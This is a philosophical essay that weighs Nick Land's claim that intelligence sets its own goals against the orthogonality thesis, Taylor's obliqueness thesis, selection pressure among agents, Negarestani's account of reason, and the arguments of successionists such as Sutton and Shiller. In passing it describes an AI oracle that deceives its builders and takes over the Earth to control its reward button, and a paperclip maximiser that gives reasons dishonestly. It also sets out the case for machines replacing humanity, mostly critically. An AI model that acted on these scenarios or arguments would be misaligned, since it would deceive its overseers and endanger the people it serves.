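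Land answered the orthogonality thesis in a series of posts from 2013 onwards on his blog Outside in, better known as Xenosystems. In "Against Orthogonality" he claims that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues from natural history: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, every final goal in nature began as a means to something else and outgrew that role. For example, eating and forming alliances helped our ancestors to leave descendants, who now enjoy food and friendship for their own sake.

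Intelligence is the most general means, since it improves all the others. Land therefore expects this overgrowth of means to end in a mind that wants above all to become more intelligent.

The history may well be right, but it supports a different conclusion. The same process turned means into many ends, including sweetness, sex, status, play and curiosity, and these have not merged into one. Animals also needed to want such things directly because their reasoning is limited. A fox, for example, cannot work out that catching rabbits will help it leave descendants, so it has to want rabbits for themselves. An agent that can reason from its goal to the necessary steps has less need to want each step for itself, although a habit of wanting useful things would still save it some reasoning time. Land's argument is therefore more plausible for limited minds with little time to reason than for the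 superintelligence he has in view.

In "Stupid Monsters", Land claims that a mind thinks only if something motivates it to, and he calls this motive the "will-to-think". He argues that any advanced intelligence must act on itself as it thinks, so it will examine its own goals, and he finds it laughable that such a mind would keep obeying an outside command. As evidence, he points out that natural selection failed to keep human brains devoted to spreading genes, and that Moses's commandments were little more effective. He adds that large, independent brains appeared in the biological record only a few million years ago, which suggests to him that enslaving a mind is nearly impossible.

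Brains were probably rare for more ordinary reasons. They use a lot of energy, and their benefits best justify that use in social animals that can learn from one another. The human example is stronger, but Yudkowsky also uses it as a reason to expect that engineers will fail to give an AI the goals they intend. It is good evidence that a designer can lose control of a mind's goals, but poor evidence that the mind will then value intelligence above everything, since people who use contraception mostly do so for the sake of a career, a marriage or a quiet life.

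"Pythia Unbound" considers a scenario that was then being discussed at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Engineers build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and reward each correct answer by pressing a button. The oracle gives useful answers until people trust it. When they ask it to cure a rare disease, it supplies the design for a virus that is actually a tiny machine under its control, and these machines convert the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and guarding it forever. Land urges the oracle to forget the button and rebuild the solar system as a computer. But the oracle in the story has already outwitted humanity and still pursues button presses. Land's advice states a preference about what the oracle should do next but gives it no reason to agree.

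In "Will-to-Think", Land comes closest to offering an argument that intelligence sets its own goals. He responds to a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the murders and he opposes murder now. Land's version of the pill would greatly increase Gandhi's intelligence and might also change his values, in ways he could understand only after swallowing it. Land thinks that anyone who refuses this pill must trust something else over intelligence as a guide to what is right. He considers this self-defeating, because a person would have to use his intelligence to defend the refusal.

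The new pill is a better model of what learning does to people, because people can't know before they study philosophy which of their convictions will survive it. But Gandhi has more than two options, since he could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first think harder about which changes to his values he would count as improvements. Trusting intelligence to find good means is also different from trusting a stranger who has Gandhi's memories to choose new ends.

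Land adds that nobody can consider whether to obey the will-to-think without already obeying it. Considering the question does take some thinking, but it doesn't commit anyone to unlimited thinking, just as a chess player who considers how long to spend on a move can sensibly decide on two minutes. Reza Negarestani, replying to Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), describes a position that "immunizes itself against reasons", a phrase that fits this passage of Land's.

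### Whether a paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips

The dispute becomes clearer if one follows a paperclip maximiser as it grows more intelligent and looks for the moment when it would change its goal.

Learning physics, buying mines and improving its own software all help a paperclip maximizer make more paperclips, so doing these things gives it no reason to change its goal. Its first real opportunity to change comes when it can rewrite the goal, and it has to judge the rewrite by the goal it has now. Suppose it expects to make 10³⁰ paperclips if it keeps the goal, and almost none if it switches to pursuing intelligence for its own sake. It would keep the goal even if switching made it a thousand times more capable, because its new self would use that capability for something other than paperclips.

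There are exceptions, but they don't help Land much. Suppose rivals will probably destroy any pure paperclip maximiser, so that it has a 1 per cent chance of survival and can expect only 10²⁸ paperclips. If it rewrote itself to spend nine tenths of its resources on whatever pleased the rivals, and this raised its chance of survival to 90 per cent, it could expect 9 × 10²⁸. It would then change its goal, but only to get more paperclips, and it would keep as much of the old goal as it could.

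A paperclip maximiser may also discover that it wants paperclips only because of an accident in its training. Land and his followers expect a reflective mind to find this intolerable. Yet people who learn that natural selection gave them their love for their children go on loving them. The discovery would trouble an agent that also wanted its goals to have a respectable origin, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't want that.

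A change in how the agent understands the world is more dangerous to its goal. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept. An agent that describes the world in terms of quantum fields has to decide which arrangements of them count as paperclips, and whether a clip a few atoms long or a perfect simulation of one would qualify. Its original goal may not settle these questions. Whatever it decides, it will in some sense have a new goal, although making tiny clips is no more elevated a goal than making ordinary ones.

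The goal could also fail through bad engineering. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, describes a mind in which one simple part scores possible futures while the other parts keep getting smarter. The smarter parts could develop drives of their own and find ways around the simple one. AI safety researchers would call this a failure of alignment, meaning that the system no longer pursues the goal its builders intended. Something similar happened to humans, who often outwit the rewards that natural selection set up.

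So the paperclip maximiser might lose its goal through mistranslation or internal revolt, but it never reasons its way from the goal of making paperclips to the goal of increasing intelligence. Land needs that step to support his claim that intelligence by its nature wills its own increase.

### Taylor's intermediate position

The two accidental routes suggest that goals may change with intelligence without converging. Taylor defended this view in 2024 as the obliqueness thesis. Orthogonality puts intelligence and goals at right angles, and Land puts them on a single diagonal, while Taylor puts them at some angle in between. In her view, much of what goes on in an advanced mind is partly belief and partly value, so the mind does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

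One of her arguments shows how hard it can be to separate the two. In decision theory, an agent assigns a probability P(w) to each possible state of the world w and a value U(a,w) to taking action a in that state. It then chooses the action with the highest total of

P(w) × U(a,w)

added up over all states. Now take a second agent with different probabilities P′(w), and let its values be U(a,w) × P(w)/P′(w). The product is the same in every state, so the two agents always act alike. For example, one man puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent. Another puts it at 40 per cent, but cares half as much as the first about anything that happens on a wet day and a third more about anything that happens on a dry one. They will carry umbrellas on the same occasions, and nobody watching them could say whether they differ in belief or in taste.

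Taylor thinks that intelligence obviously affects beliefs, and that if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, intelligence probably affects values too. She rightly regards this as one of her weaker arguments, because it shows only that an observer cannot infer a mind's values from its behaviour. Somebody who could inspect the mind's workings might still find a part that never changes.

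Her argument from limited computing power is stronger. Theorists often describe an ideal agent as one whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Avoiding every such trap takes more calculation than any real mind can do, but more intelligent agents can avoid more of them. Becoming more intelligent therefore changes what an agent wants, at least by making its preferences more consistent.

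Taylor models the process on logical induction, an algorithm that MIRI researchers devised to estimate the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market in which more and more computer programs trade. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market may settle on different probabilities for them, but those probabilities still shift over time to fit its other estimates. Taylor thinks values are likewise partly free and partly responsive to thought.

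She uses the same model to argue against Land. Consistency rules out some sets of preferences but leaves a great many, so intelligent minds need not all share the same final goal. She still thinks he is closer to the truth than his opponents. She guesses that values lie about 3 degrees from his diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what such a number would measure.

Taylor concludes that nobody can make a superintelligence share current human values, because those values would have to change too much before they could apply to the world as a superintelligence would understand it. Even if she is right, it matters a great deal which kind of superintelligence people build, unless all superintelligences would end up with the same values, a view she rejects.

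### Selection among agents

Land can also reach his conclusion without assuming that any mind changes its goal. Agents that pursue intelligence might outgrow the rest, just as resistant bacteria take over an infection treated with an antibiotic even though no individual bacterium has changed.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, is the fullest version of this argument. Lumpenspace grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, which the post calls logical orthogonality, but denies empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary, simple-minded goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace adds that the winners need not be kind to humans.

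The argument is that keeping a fixed goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. To keep wanting paperclips, an agent must preserve the concept of bent wire every time its understanding of physics is overturned, reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off competitors without these constraints. Lumpenspace grants that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and power as means, but expects it to lose eventually to rivals that pursue them directly.

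How soon the paperclip maximiser would lose depends on how much more slowly it grows. Suppose it and a rival start with equal resources, and the rival doubles its resources every period. The table shows the paperclip maximiser's share of their combined resources if its growth rate is slightly lower.

| Reduction in growth rate | After 10 periods | After 100 periods | After 266 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
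| 1% | 48.7% | 37.7% | 20.9% |
| 5% | 43.7% | 7.4% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 37.4% | 0.59% | 0.0001% |

The table stops at 266 periods because that many doublings would take the rival from a single atom to about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. With a 1 per cent penalty, the paperclip maximiser would still own a fifth of everything when the race ended. With a 10 per cent penalty, it would be practically extinct. A war could speed this up by turning a small lead into total victory, but lumpenspace does not estimate the penalty.

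An agent devoted to intelligence might not even have an easier task than one devoted to making paperclips. "Intelligence" is also a human concept, and the agent would have to decide what counts as more of it whenever its theories changed, whereas paperclips are easy to count. It would also have to guard against successors that only looked intelligent.

Selection also needs competitors. A single AI might gain such a lead that it could suppress all rivals, and then a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, would need to win only once. Lumpenspace calls this possibility "the real crux", and replies that such a ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. But an orthogonalist already accepts that the ruler would need to stay intelligent, and the reply doesn't show that it would stop using its intelligence to make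 paperclips. Selection could resume among the ruler's own copies. The ruler could work against this, much as a healthy body suppresses most cells that multiply at its expense, but such controls can fail, as they do in cancer.

One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence. Ants, the commenter argued, are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well, even though they adapted through the slow feedback of biological evolution. Small digital agents that replicated with almost no effort and copied useful tricks from one another might overwhelm a few very clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with us for the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer about ants, but it works less well against the digital agents, which could adapt far faster than any insect.

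Another commenter questioned why a strong desire for intelligence should crowd out other desires. Many goals require endless learning even though learning is not their aim. Two people who want to remain friends for ever will have to keep growing or they will bore each other, but their goal is the friendship. Selection may eliminate agents that refuse to learn, but the survivors could still have a wide range of goals.

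Lumpenspace is better than Land at saying what would count against the argument. Lumpenspace would make concessions if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that sought intelligence. Experimenters can already look for the first of these in language models. The post's existing evidence comes from humans, whose appetite for exploring the next valley led them to map the cosmic microwave background, and whose taste for status led them to chess and category theory. This is good evidence that goals become broader and stranger as minds improve. It is also evidence against goals converging on a single end, because the same minds produced Las Vegas, which lumpenspace also mentions.

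### If Land were right

Suppose, though, that every advanced mind would come to want its own intelligence above all else. Land treats fear of this outcome as no argument against the forecast, and he is right, since a forecast can be both dreadful and true. But its truth would not make the outcome good or make it wrong to resist, just as doctors are right to treat the sick even though everyone eventually dies.

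In "Intelligence and the Good", Land tries to supply the missing value. A person who notices his own stupidity can accept it or try to overcome it, and Land holds that even a confused effort to become more intelligent is good in itself. Most people would agree that understanding more is usually good, but they could give reasons, such as wanting to cure a disease, raise their children well, or find out how stars form. Land's superintelligence would have no such purpose. Lumpenspace doubts that it would use the stars to make paperclips "when they could buy higher capacity for spending stars". But an agent that always chose more capacity would never decide what the capacity was for.

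Land could reply that intelligence needs no further purpose. Elsewhere he defines it as the production of local order that sustains itself against the general tendency to disorder, so he can measure it without asking what it is for. But this definition is not a reason to want as much intelligence as possible, since cancers and secret police forces also maintain themselves against disorder for a time. Whether machine minds could have lives that matter morally is a separate question, which their place at the end of a process would not answer.

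Pollack draws the opposite lesson from Land's premises. If the only purposes in nature are overgrown habits of survival, then nothing in nature obliges anyone to side with intelligence, and he is free to choose the health and happiness of human societies instead. He thinks only God could provide a purpose with more authority. Many philosophers would reject that choice between God and mere preference, but Land can't answer Pollack by appealing to an objective good outside nature, since he denies that there is one. On Land's account, human affection and curiosity have the same origin as the will-to-think.

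Inevitability would also not be a reason to hurry. If every superintelligence ends up with the same goal whoever builds it, starting earlier makes that result come sooner but doesn't improve it. People who wanted a different result would have reason to delay it as long as they could, and in the meantime to build only machines that aren't clever enough to set their own goals.

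## The argument that machines can continue human reason

Several accelerationists who learned from Land agree with him that machines may leave present-day humanity behind, but they reject his conclusion that people can only let this happen. They think people can still argue about what technology is for, and that any machine worth calling intelligent would have to take part in that argument.

### Taking technology out of capitalism

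Srnicek and Williams make the political case in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, which the website Critical Legal Thinking published in May 2013. They share Marx's view that machinery remains useful after it stops being capital. They call the existing infrastructure "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism" and want to repurpose it rather than smash it.

Srnicek and Williams argue that capitalism once drove technology forward and now holds it back. Companies fight over patents and rerelease the same products with small changes, while better machines reduce neither people's work nor their stress. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working day would shrink to three hours, and they take the failure of that prediction as a sign that capitalism wastes its own progress. They also distinguish speed from acceleration, as Williams did in criticizing Land,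 and say that acceleration includes finding new directions and choosing among them.

Their argument has held up no better than Williams's complaint about consumer gadgets if it is about how much gets invented under capitalism. Srnicek and Williams wrote that only a post-capitalist society could deliver what the space programmes of the mid-twentieth century had promised, but a private company, SpaceX, has since built rocket stages that land and fly again. The argument is stronger if it is about what kinds of things get invented. Drug companies, for example, have little reason to develop a new antibiotic, because doctors would hold it in reserve and little of it would be sold. Still, a bad incentive under capitalism doesn't show that another system would do better.

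Srnicek and Williams propose planning as the alternative, using the modelling and data analysis that capitalist firms already use. Their favourite precedent is Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government began in Chile in 1971. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked them for signs of trouble. The military coup of 1973 ended the project, so nobody knows how it would have performed over a decade. Srnicek and Williams also cite Soviet experiments with linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. They admit that both efforts failed, and blame the political and technical limits of the time. They call their belief in technology's unused potential a "wager", and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

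*Inventing the Future* (2015), by Srnicek and Williams, called for full automation, a shorter working week, a weaker work ethic and a basic income for everybody, which the manifesto had not demanded. These demands support one another. A basic income would let people refuse bad jobs, so employers would have to pay more for unpleasant work, and the higher wages would give them a reason to automate it. Srnicek and Williams insist that the income be enough to live on and come on top of public services, because a small payment in place of the welfare state would mostly subsidise low wages.

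The programme has no one to carry it out. Marx relied on the working class, which could stop production by striking. Srnicek and Williams write in the manifesto that no ready-made global working class exists, and that the left must assemble one from people in scattered and insecure jobs. They call for an "ecology of organisations" rather than naming an ideal one. It would include a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, the club of economists and writers that prepared the revival of free-market politics. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because more than thirty years passed between the society's founding in 1947 and Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979, and its ideas appealed to people who already had money.

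Automation makes this problem worse. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so full automation would take away workers' leverage just when they needed it to win a basic income. Paying £12,000 a year to 50 million adults would cost £600 billion a year, and much of that would have to come from whoever owned the machines. Srnicek and Williams could reply that people should win the income first, while employers still need them. That order is sensible, but faster automation would then have to wait for a political victory that Srnicek and Williams don't know how to bring about.

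Land avoids the difficulty because he thinks capital "revolutionizes itself more thoroughly" than any outside revolutionary could. The left's lack of an agent weakens Srnicek and Williams's claim to be more practical than the marches and assemblies they dismiss as "folk politics". It does not make the left's demands wrong, and a government could adopt any of them separately.

### Remaking human nature

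Srnicek and Williams also hoped to revive the dream of expanding beyond the Earth and "our immediate bodily forms". Laboria Cuboniks, a collective of six feminist writers and artists, discussed the body in *Xenofeminism: A Politics for Alienation* (2015), better known as the *Xenofeminist Manifesto*. They argue that even a natural inequality between men and women would deserve no respect, because people can alter nature, and they end with the slogan "If nature is unjust, change nature!" People who defend unequal roles for men and women often say that nature assigned them, and a common reply, different from the xenofeminists', is that society did.

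One of Laboria Cuboniks' examples is hormones, which transgender people have learned to obtain and use, sometimes without a doctor's permission, and have taught each other about online. The group wants more technology to work this way, but doesn't think technology liberates anyone by itself while a few companies control it. It also calls for the abolition of gender, by which it means that power should no longer depend on sex, not that everyone should be alike.

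The slogan removes a bad objection to changing nature, but it gives no basis for choosing which changes to make. A eugenicist could also call nature unjust, so the xenofeminists need their further demand that everybody be able to use the technology and help decide its purpose.

Ray Brassier defends the same freedom in more general terms in "Prometheanism and its Critics", an essay in the 2014 reader *#Accelerate*. He uses "Prometheanism" to mean the view that there is no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and their world. The name comes from Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire from the gods. Brassier argues against the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who thinks human life depends on a balance between what people make and what they receive without choosing, such as birth, suffering and death.

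Brassier asks where this balance between the given and the made comes from. If God designed human beings, tampering with the design might be wrong, but without a designer the balance is just how things turned out. Vaccines and anaesthetics have already changed it, and few people would want to undo those changes.

This is a good answer to anyone who holds the balance sacred, but a practical worry remains. People who redesign their own minds might damage the abilities they would need to notice a mistake. Whether they could correct themselves depends on what reasoning is and who can do it, questions Negarestani has answered at greater length than any other accelerationist.

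### Reason as a shared practice

Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence. He then turned to the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who explain thought in terms of the rules speakers hold one another to.

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), Negarestani starts from the difference between sentience and sapience. A sentient creature responds to its surroundings, while a sapient one can also recognise a rule and ask whether it is a good one. Brandom illustrates the difference with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who says the same word also commits herself to the claims that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green, and other people can challenge her if she denies either.

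Following Sellars, Negarestani calls the child's practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. The game has rules but no referee, so the players have to correct one another. Nobody can play alone, because a player who alone decided what counted as a mistake could never make one. Each claim commits a player to further claims she may not have foreseen. Someone who declares that all men are born free but owns slaves has conflicting commitments, and must either free the slaves or withdraw the declaration.

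Negarestani applies this to the word "human". He treats being human as a commitment whose consequences people have to keep working out, not merely as a biological fact. He thinks traditional humanists, who praise human nature, and antihumanists, who attack it, are both wrong to assume that it is fixed. He borrows the French philosopher Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and compares reason to the tide that washes away each portrait people draw of themselves. Negarestani calls this continual revision "inhumanism" and thinks humanism leads to it when people take humanism seriously.

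*The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014) extends Negarestani's account of reason to machines. If reasoning is something agents do, one can ask which simpler abilities make it up, such as telling things apart, remembering what one has said and noticing that two claims conflict. None of these is necessarily limited to animals. Early AI researchers tried to write down the rules of thought and have a computer apply them. Negarestani thinks this reverses the proper order, because applying a written rule takes skill, and a further rule for that skill would also take skill to apply. He looks instead for the practical skills from which rule-following could develop. He concludes that a machine could acquire them, and that only automating reasoning would remove the mystery from thought.

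*Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) develops this argument. Negarestani imagines an artificial agent that starts with little more than perception and a sense of time, then adds abilities one by one. The agent doesn't become a general intelligence until it lives among other agents and shares a language in which they can correct one another.

O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, finds this account compelling but too narrow, because it leaves out feeling and much of art. A painter can solve a problem on the canvas without being able to say what the solution was. If O'Sullivan is right, a machine could meet Negarestani's standard and still continue only part of human life. Newborn babies would not meet it. Negarestani could reply that babies will learn to give reasons, but he would need another basis for what people owe to those who never will. When he posted a summary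 of the essay, *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), he mentioned "critical objections" of his own to it and left them for another occasion.

### Capability or accountability

Land judges a machine by what it can do and how fast it increases its powers, while Negarestani also asks whether it can answer for what it does. Land would consider a trading program highly intelligent if it doubled its money every year, even if it could not explain or reconsider a single trade. Negarestani would consider it a powerful tool. Land would also expect that program to buy a slower machine that makes promises, admits when it has broken one, explains why and changes its behavior. Negarestani would say that nobody may own the slower machine, because he regards being human as "a normative entitlement, a transferable right" that any agent able to hold itself to norms can acquire.

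His standard is harder to apply than Land's. A language model can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it when a user objects, but it may give up a true claim as readily as a false one. A player of Sellars's game has to stand by commitments as well as revise them. A fair examiner would therefore have to check whether the model kept its commitments over time, even when that was difficult.

"A Darkness unto Itself", a later essay in Triple Ampersand, keeps *Intelligence and Spirit* as a standard for rational agency but no longer treats the book's account of development as the likely path of today's AI. The essay argues that present systems can act more and more effectively without becoming able to justify what they do. This is a large concession, because it allows that powerful machines may never join the practice of giving reasons, an outcome much closer to what Land predicted.

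### The quarrel over reasons

In December 2025, Negarestani attacked Land in Triple Ampersand. His main charge is that Land has protected his position from every possible objection. According to Negarestani, Land dismisses any argument against technocapital as a symptom of human panic about becoming obsolete. Land then appeals to time, competition or the market, which nobody can question as they could a person making an argument.

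Negarestani thinks this confuses winning with being right. Even if an intelligence that improves itself outcompetes one that doesn't, that doesn't show that it should. He makes the same point about prices, which record what people did under particular conditions of power and scarcity but don't justify those conditions. He also attacks an argument about Pythia, Land's name for the oracle that escapes its builders. Land claims that if we have to go through Pythia to get anything we want, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but writing is what he wants.

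He adds that survival doesn't even show what a system selects for. The thumping noise of the heart has survived along with its pumping, although the noise does nothing useful. In the same way, clever firms may survive because of their size, luck or friends in government, so their survival is weak evidence that markets select for intelligence.

Vincent Le had already defended Land against the earlier version of this criticism. In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) maintains that Land can answer every objection in *Intelligence and Spirit* and never held several of the views it attacks. By Negarestani's hostile account, Le regards the demand for reasons as humanist dogma because it turns human social and linguistic habits into conditions on every possible mind. Le would let time decide instead, and expects superior intelligences to expose human illusions more reliably than discussion could. He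 draws on *Crypto-Current*, Land's book about Bitcoin. If someone tries to spend the same bitcoin twice, the network settles which payment stands through a contest of computing power, without anyone having to persuade anyone else.

The history of science gives this answer some force. Nineteenth-century physicists had good reasons to believe that light travelled through an invisible ether, and they needed experiments as well as debate to find out that they were wrong. But an experiment can refute a theory only if people can say what the theory predicts and what would count as failure. Bitcoin also depends on rules that people chose. Its users argued for years about the size of its blocks, and in 2017 it split into two currencies. Land does not say what his process tests, so his followers can treat anything that survives it as proof.

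Negarestani's essay was closer to Land's position than his polemic suggests. In Part II of *The Labor of the Inhuman*, he wrote that reason has a programme of revision "over which human has no hold", and he wondered whether what remained would still deserve the name "human". O'Sullivan noticed the resemblance to Land's teleoplexy, since both describe a process that evaluates itself and reshapes the present from a future it has helped to build. By 2025 Negarestani was putting much more weight on people's power to challenge and correct any system that claims authority over them. That power distinguishes his philosophy from Land's, but the 2014 essay does not secure it.

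### Whether norms can bind a stronger machine

Negarestani has shown that victory isn't a justification. A machine could still seize the power stations without any justification, so his argument is a good reason not to admire Land's process, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that the process won't happen.

The argument that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make about economies also applies to norms, which restrain the powerful mainly when the powerful need other people. Suppose a company can earn £100 million if it ignores every complaint, or £130 million, after the expense of dealing with complaints, if it keeps the trust of its workers and customers. It will deal with the complaints. If machines then replace most of the workers, and the company can earn £140 million while ignoring everybody, it will stop dealing with complaints, even though nobody has shown that the complaints were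 mistaken.

A machine could also take part in the exchange of reasons dishonestly. The paperclip maximiser would give excellent reasons and keep its promises only as long as doing so produced more paperclips. Negarestani grants that agents can exploit norms, but replies that cheating is possible only where there are rules to break. He is right, but this does not prevent cheating, just as forgers' dependence on real money does not prevent forgery.

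Negarestani's practical proposal is to build institutions in which people can challenge, limit and repair powerful systems. These institutions would have to exist before a machine stronger than its makers could resist them. Someone would also need enough authority to impose them on AI companies that were racing one another. Negarestani doesn't say who would have that authority, and he acknowledged in 2014 that rationalism is "not a substitute for a political project". Srnicek and Williams's programme has the same problem.

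Even an honest machine might endanger humanity. Glass Bead's *Inhumanism, Reason, Blackness, Feminism* presents inhumanism as the recognition that the aims of human reason may displace the human. A machine that had sincerely joined the practice of reasoning could argue that it ought to replace humanity, and on Negarestani's principles people would need a better objection than that they are human.

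## The moral case for and against replacing human beings

Successionism is the view that replacing humanity with machine intelligences would be acceptable or good. Many of its supporters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, were not influenced by Land. The most careful argument for it is the philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017).

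Writers on both sides often treat four separate claims as one: that machines will replace human beings, that this would be permissible, that it would be good, and that people should hasten it. Each claim needs its own support. An earthquake may be certain without being good. A couple may be free to move abroad even if nobody benefits. It is good for children to leave home eventually, but parents shouldn't make them leave at six.

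### The death of the sun

Lyotard approached the question through the death of the sun in "Can Thought Go On Without a Body?", an essay from *The Inhuman* (1988). In this dialogue between two speakers called He and She, He points out that the sun will die in about 4.5 billion years. When a person dies, others survive to think about the death, but the sun's death will leave nobody on Earth to think about anything. Human thought depends on a body that needs the Earth's air, food and warmth. He concludes that thought can outlast the sun only if technology gives it a different body.

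She doubts that the result would be thought. People think partly because they are troubled by what they don't yet understand and desire what they lack, including one another. A machine that neither suffered nor desired might store everything humans had ever thought and have no reason to think further. The first half of the essay, read alone, supports replacement, but Lyotard doesn't settle the dispute.

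The sun's death is also a poor reason to hurry. If humanity spent 10,000 years deciding what should succeed it, the delay would use about one part in 450,000 of the time that Lyotard's speaker allows. Even if the Earth becomes too hot for life in a billion years, as many astronomers expect, the delay would use one part in 100,000 of the time left.

Ray Brassier discusses the essay in *Nihil Unbound* (2007) and argues that a new body would only postpone the end, because the stars will burn out and matter itself may decay. He concludes that reality does not depend on anyone's thinking about it, and he does not recommend replacing human beings.

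Land draws a much more violent conclusion from a similar starting point. Kant held that people can know things only as they appear to human minds. According to Le's *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (2018), Land inferred that only the death of human thought could give access to the reality beyond it, so a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would be worth striving for. But humans would learn nothing about that reality if they were dead, and machines that did the thinking instead would know things only as they appear to machines, so they would face the same limit Kant described.

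### Children of the mind

Moravec's *Mind Children* is much gentler. He expects robots to work for people for a time and then go their own way, as grown children do, while humanity fades like an elderly parent. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his description of a "post-biological life" in which "the children of our minds" flourish. He thinks little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

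Parents are usually glad when their children outdo them, but they have raised those children and normally share a good deal with them. Calling a machine a child doesn't create that history or common ground. Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't reassure him anyway, since the Nazis were human too.

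Sutton also gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

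The last step of Sutton's argument is the least secure, since clever people often work for less clever people who control money or soldiers. The comparison between species supports him better, because the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on human decisions. But his conclusion covers succession to either AI or "augmented humans", so someone could accept all four steps and still expect people to exist.

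Sutton moves quickly from a forecast to a recommendation. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". As with Land's forecast, inevitability alone doesn't justify embracing AI. Sutton gave Patel another reason, that the universe is passing from things that copy themselves, such as animals and plants, to things that intelligent beings design and understand. That change would be remarkable but could still be terrible, and Sutton concedes that some possible outcomes are bad.

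Unlike Sutton, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella requires that any AI replacing humanity be worthy of doing so. On his podcast, he asks how people should "define and create a worthy successor", by which he means an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take over. He held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and produce forms of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, we should let it.

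If machine minds turn out to have experiences, this is a reason to care about them and perhaps to create some. It doesn't yet justify the disappearance of human beings, because we could create such minds and continue to exist alongside them.

| Thinker | Will it happen? | Is it permissible? | Is it good? | Should people hasten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | Dismisses human objections | Yes, as a gain in intelligence | Yes |
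| Lyotard | Says only that the sun will die | Takes no position | Leaves it open | Takes no position |
| Brassier | Expects extinction, not replacement in particular | Takes no position | Takes no position | No |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes | Yes, because machines are our descendants | Thinks competition leaves little choice |
| Sutton | Yes, by AI or augmented humans | Yes, if voluntary | It can be | Wants people to embrace it |
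| Faggella | It may | Yes, by a worthy successor | Yes, if the successor is worthy | Wants people to define and build a worthy one |
| Shiller | Says only that it may become possible | Yes, without force | Yes | Yes, once machines would live much better lives |

### Shiller's argument

Shiller argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them.

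1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and bias without great difficulty.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
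4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Humanity can die out at little cost to anyone alive at the time, by having fewer children over several generations.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he does not call it a duty, and he would let anyone who wanted natural children have them.

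The third premise, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral claim. He defends it with a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In it, a country burns all its coal and makes life much worse in 2200. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2200 would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that it must be wrong to choose a worse future over a better one, regardless of who would live in each. He also sees no good reason to condemn people who make the future much worse for a small gain to themselves but excuse people who refuse to make it much better when that would take only a small sacrifice.

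Another possible explanation of why burning the coal is wrong is that anyone who will exist has a claim to a decent life, and the country wrongs its descendants if it leaves them a planet that can't provide one. This view implies that ruinous policies are wrong without giving anyone a reason to replace decent human lives with splendid artificial ones. Its weakness is that it gives no grounds for criticism if the people of 2200 have lives that are decent but far poorer than they could have been.

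Shiller's principle also has implications that many readers will not want to accept. He thinks it about as plausible that people should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much. The artificial creatures would in turn have a reason to let themselves be replaced whenever they could build something better.

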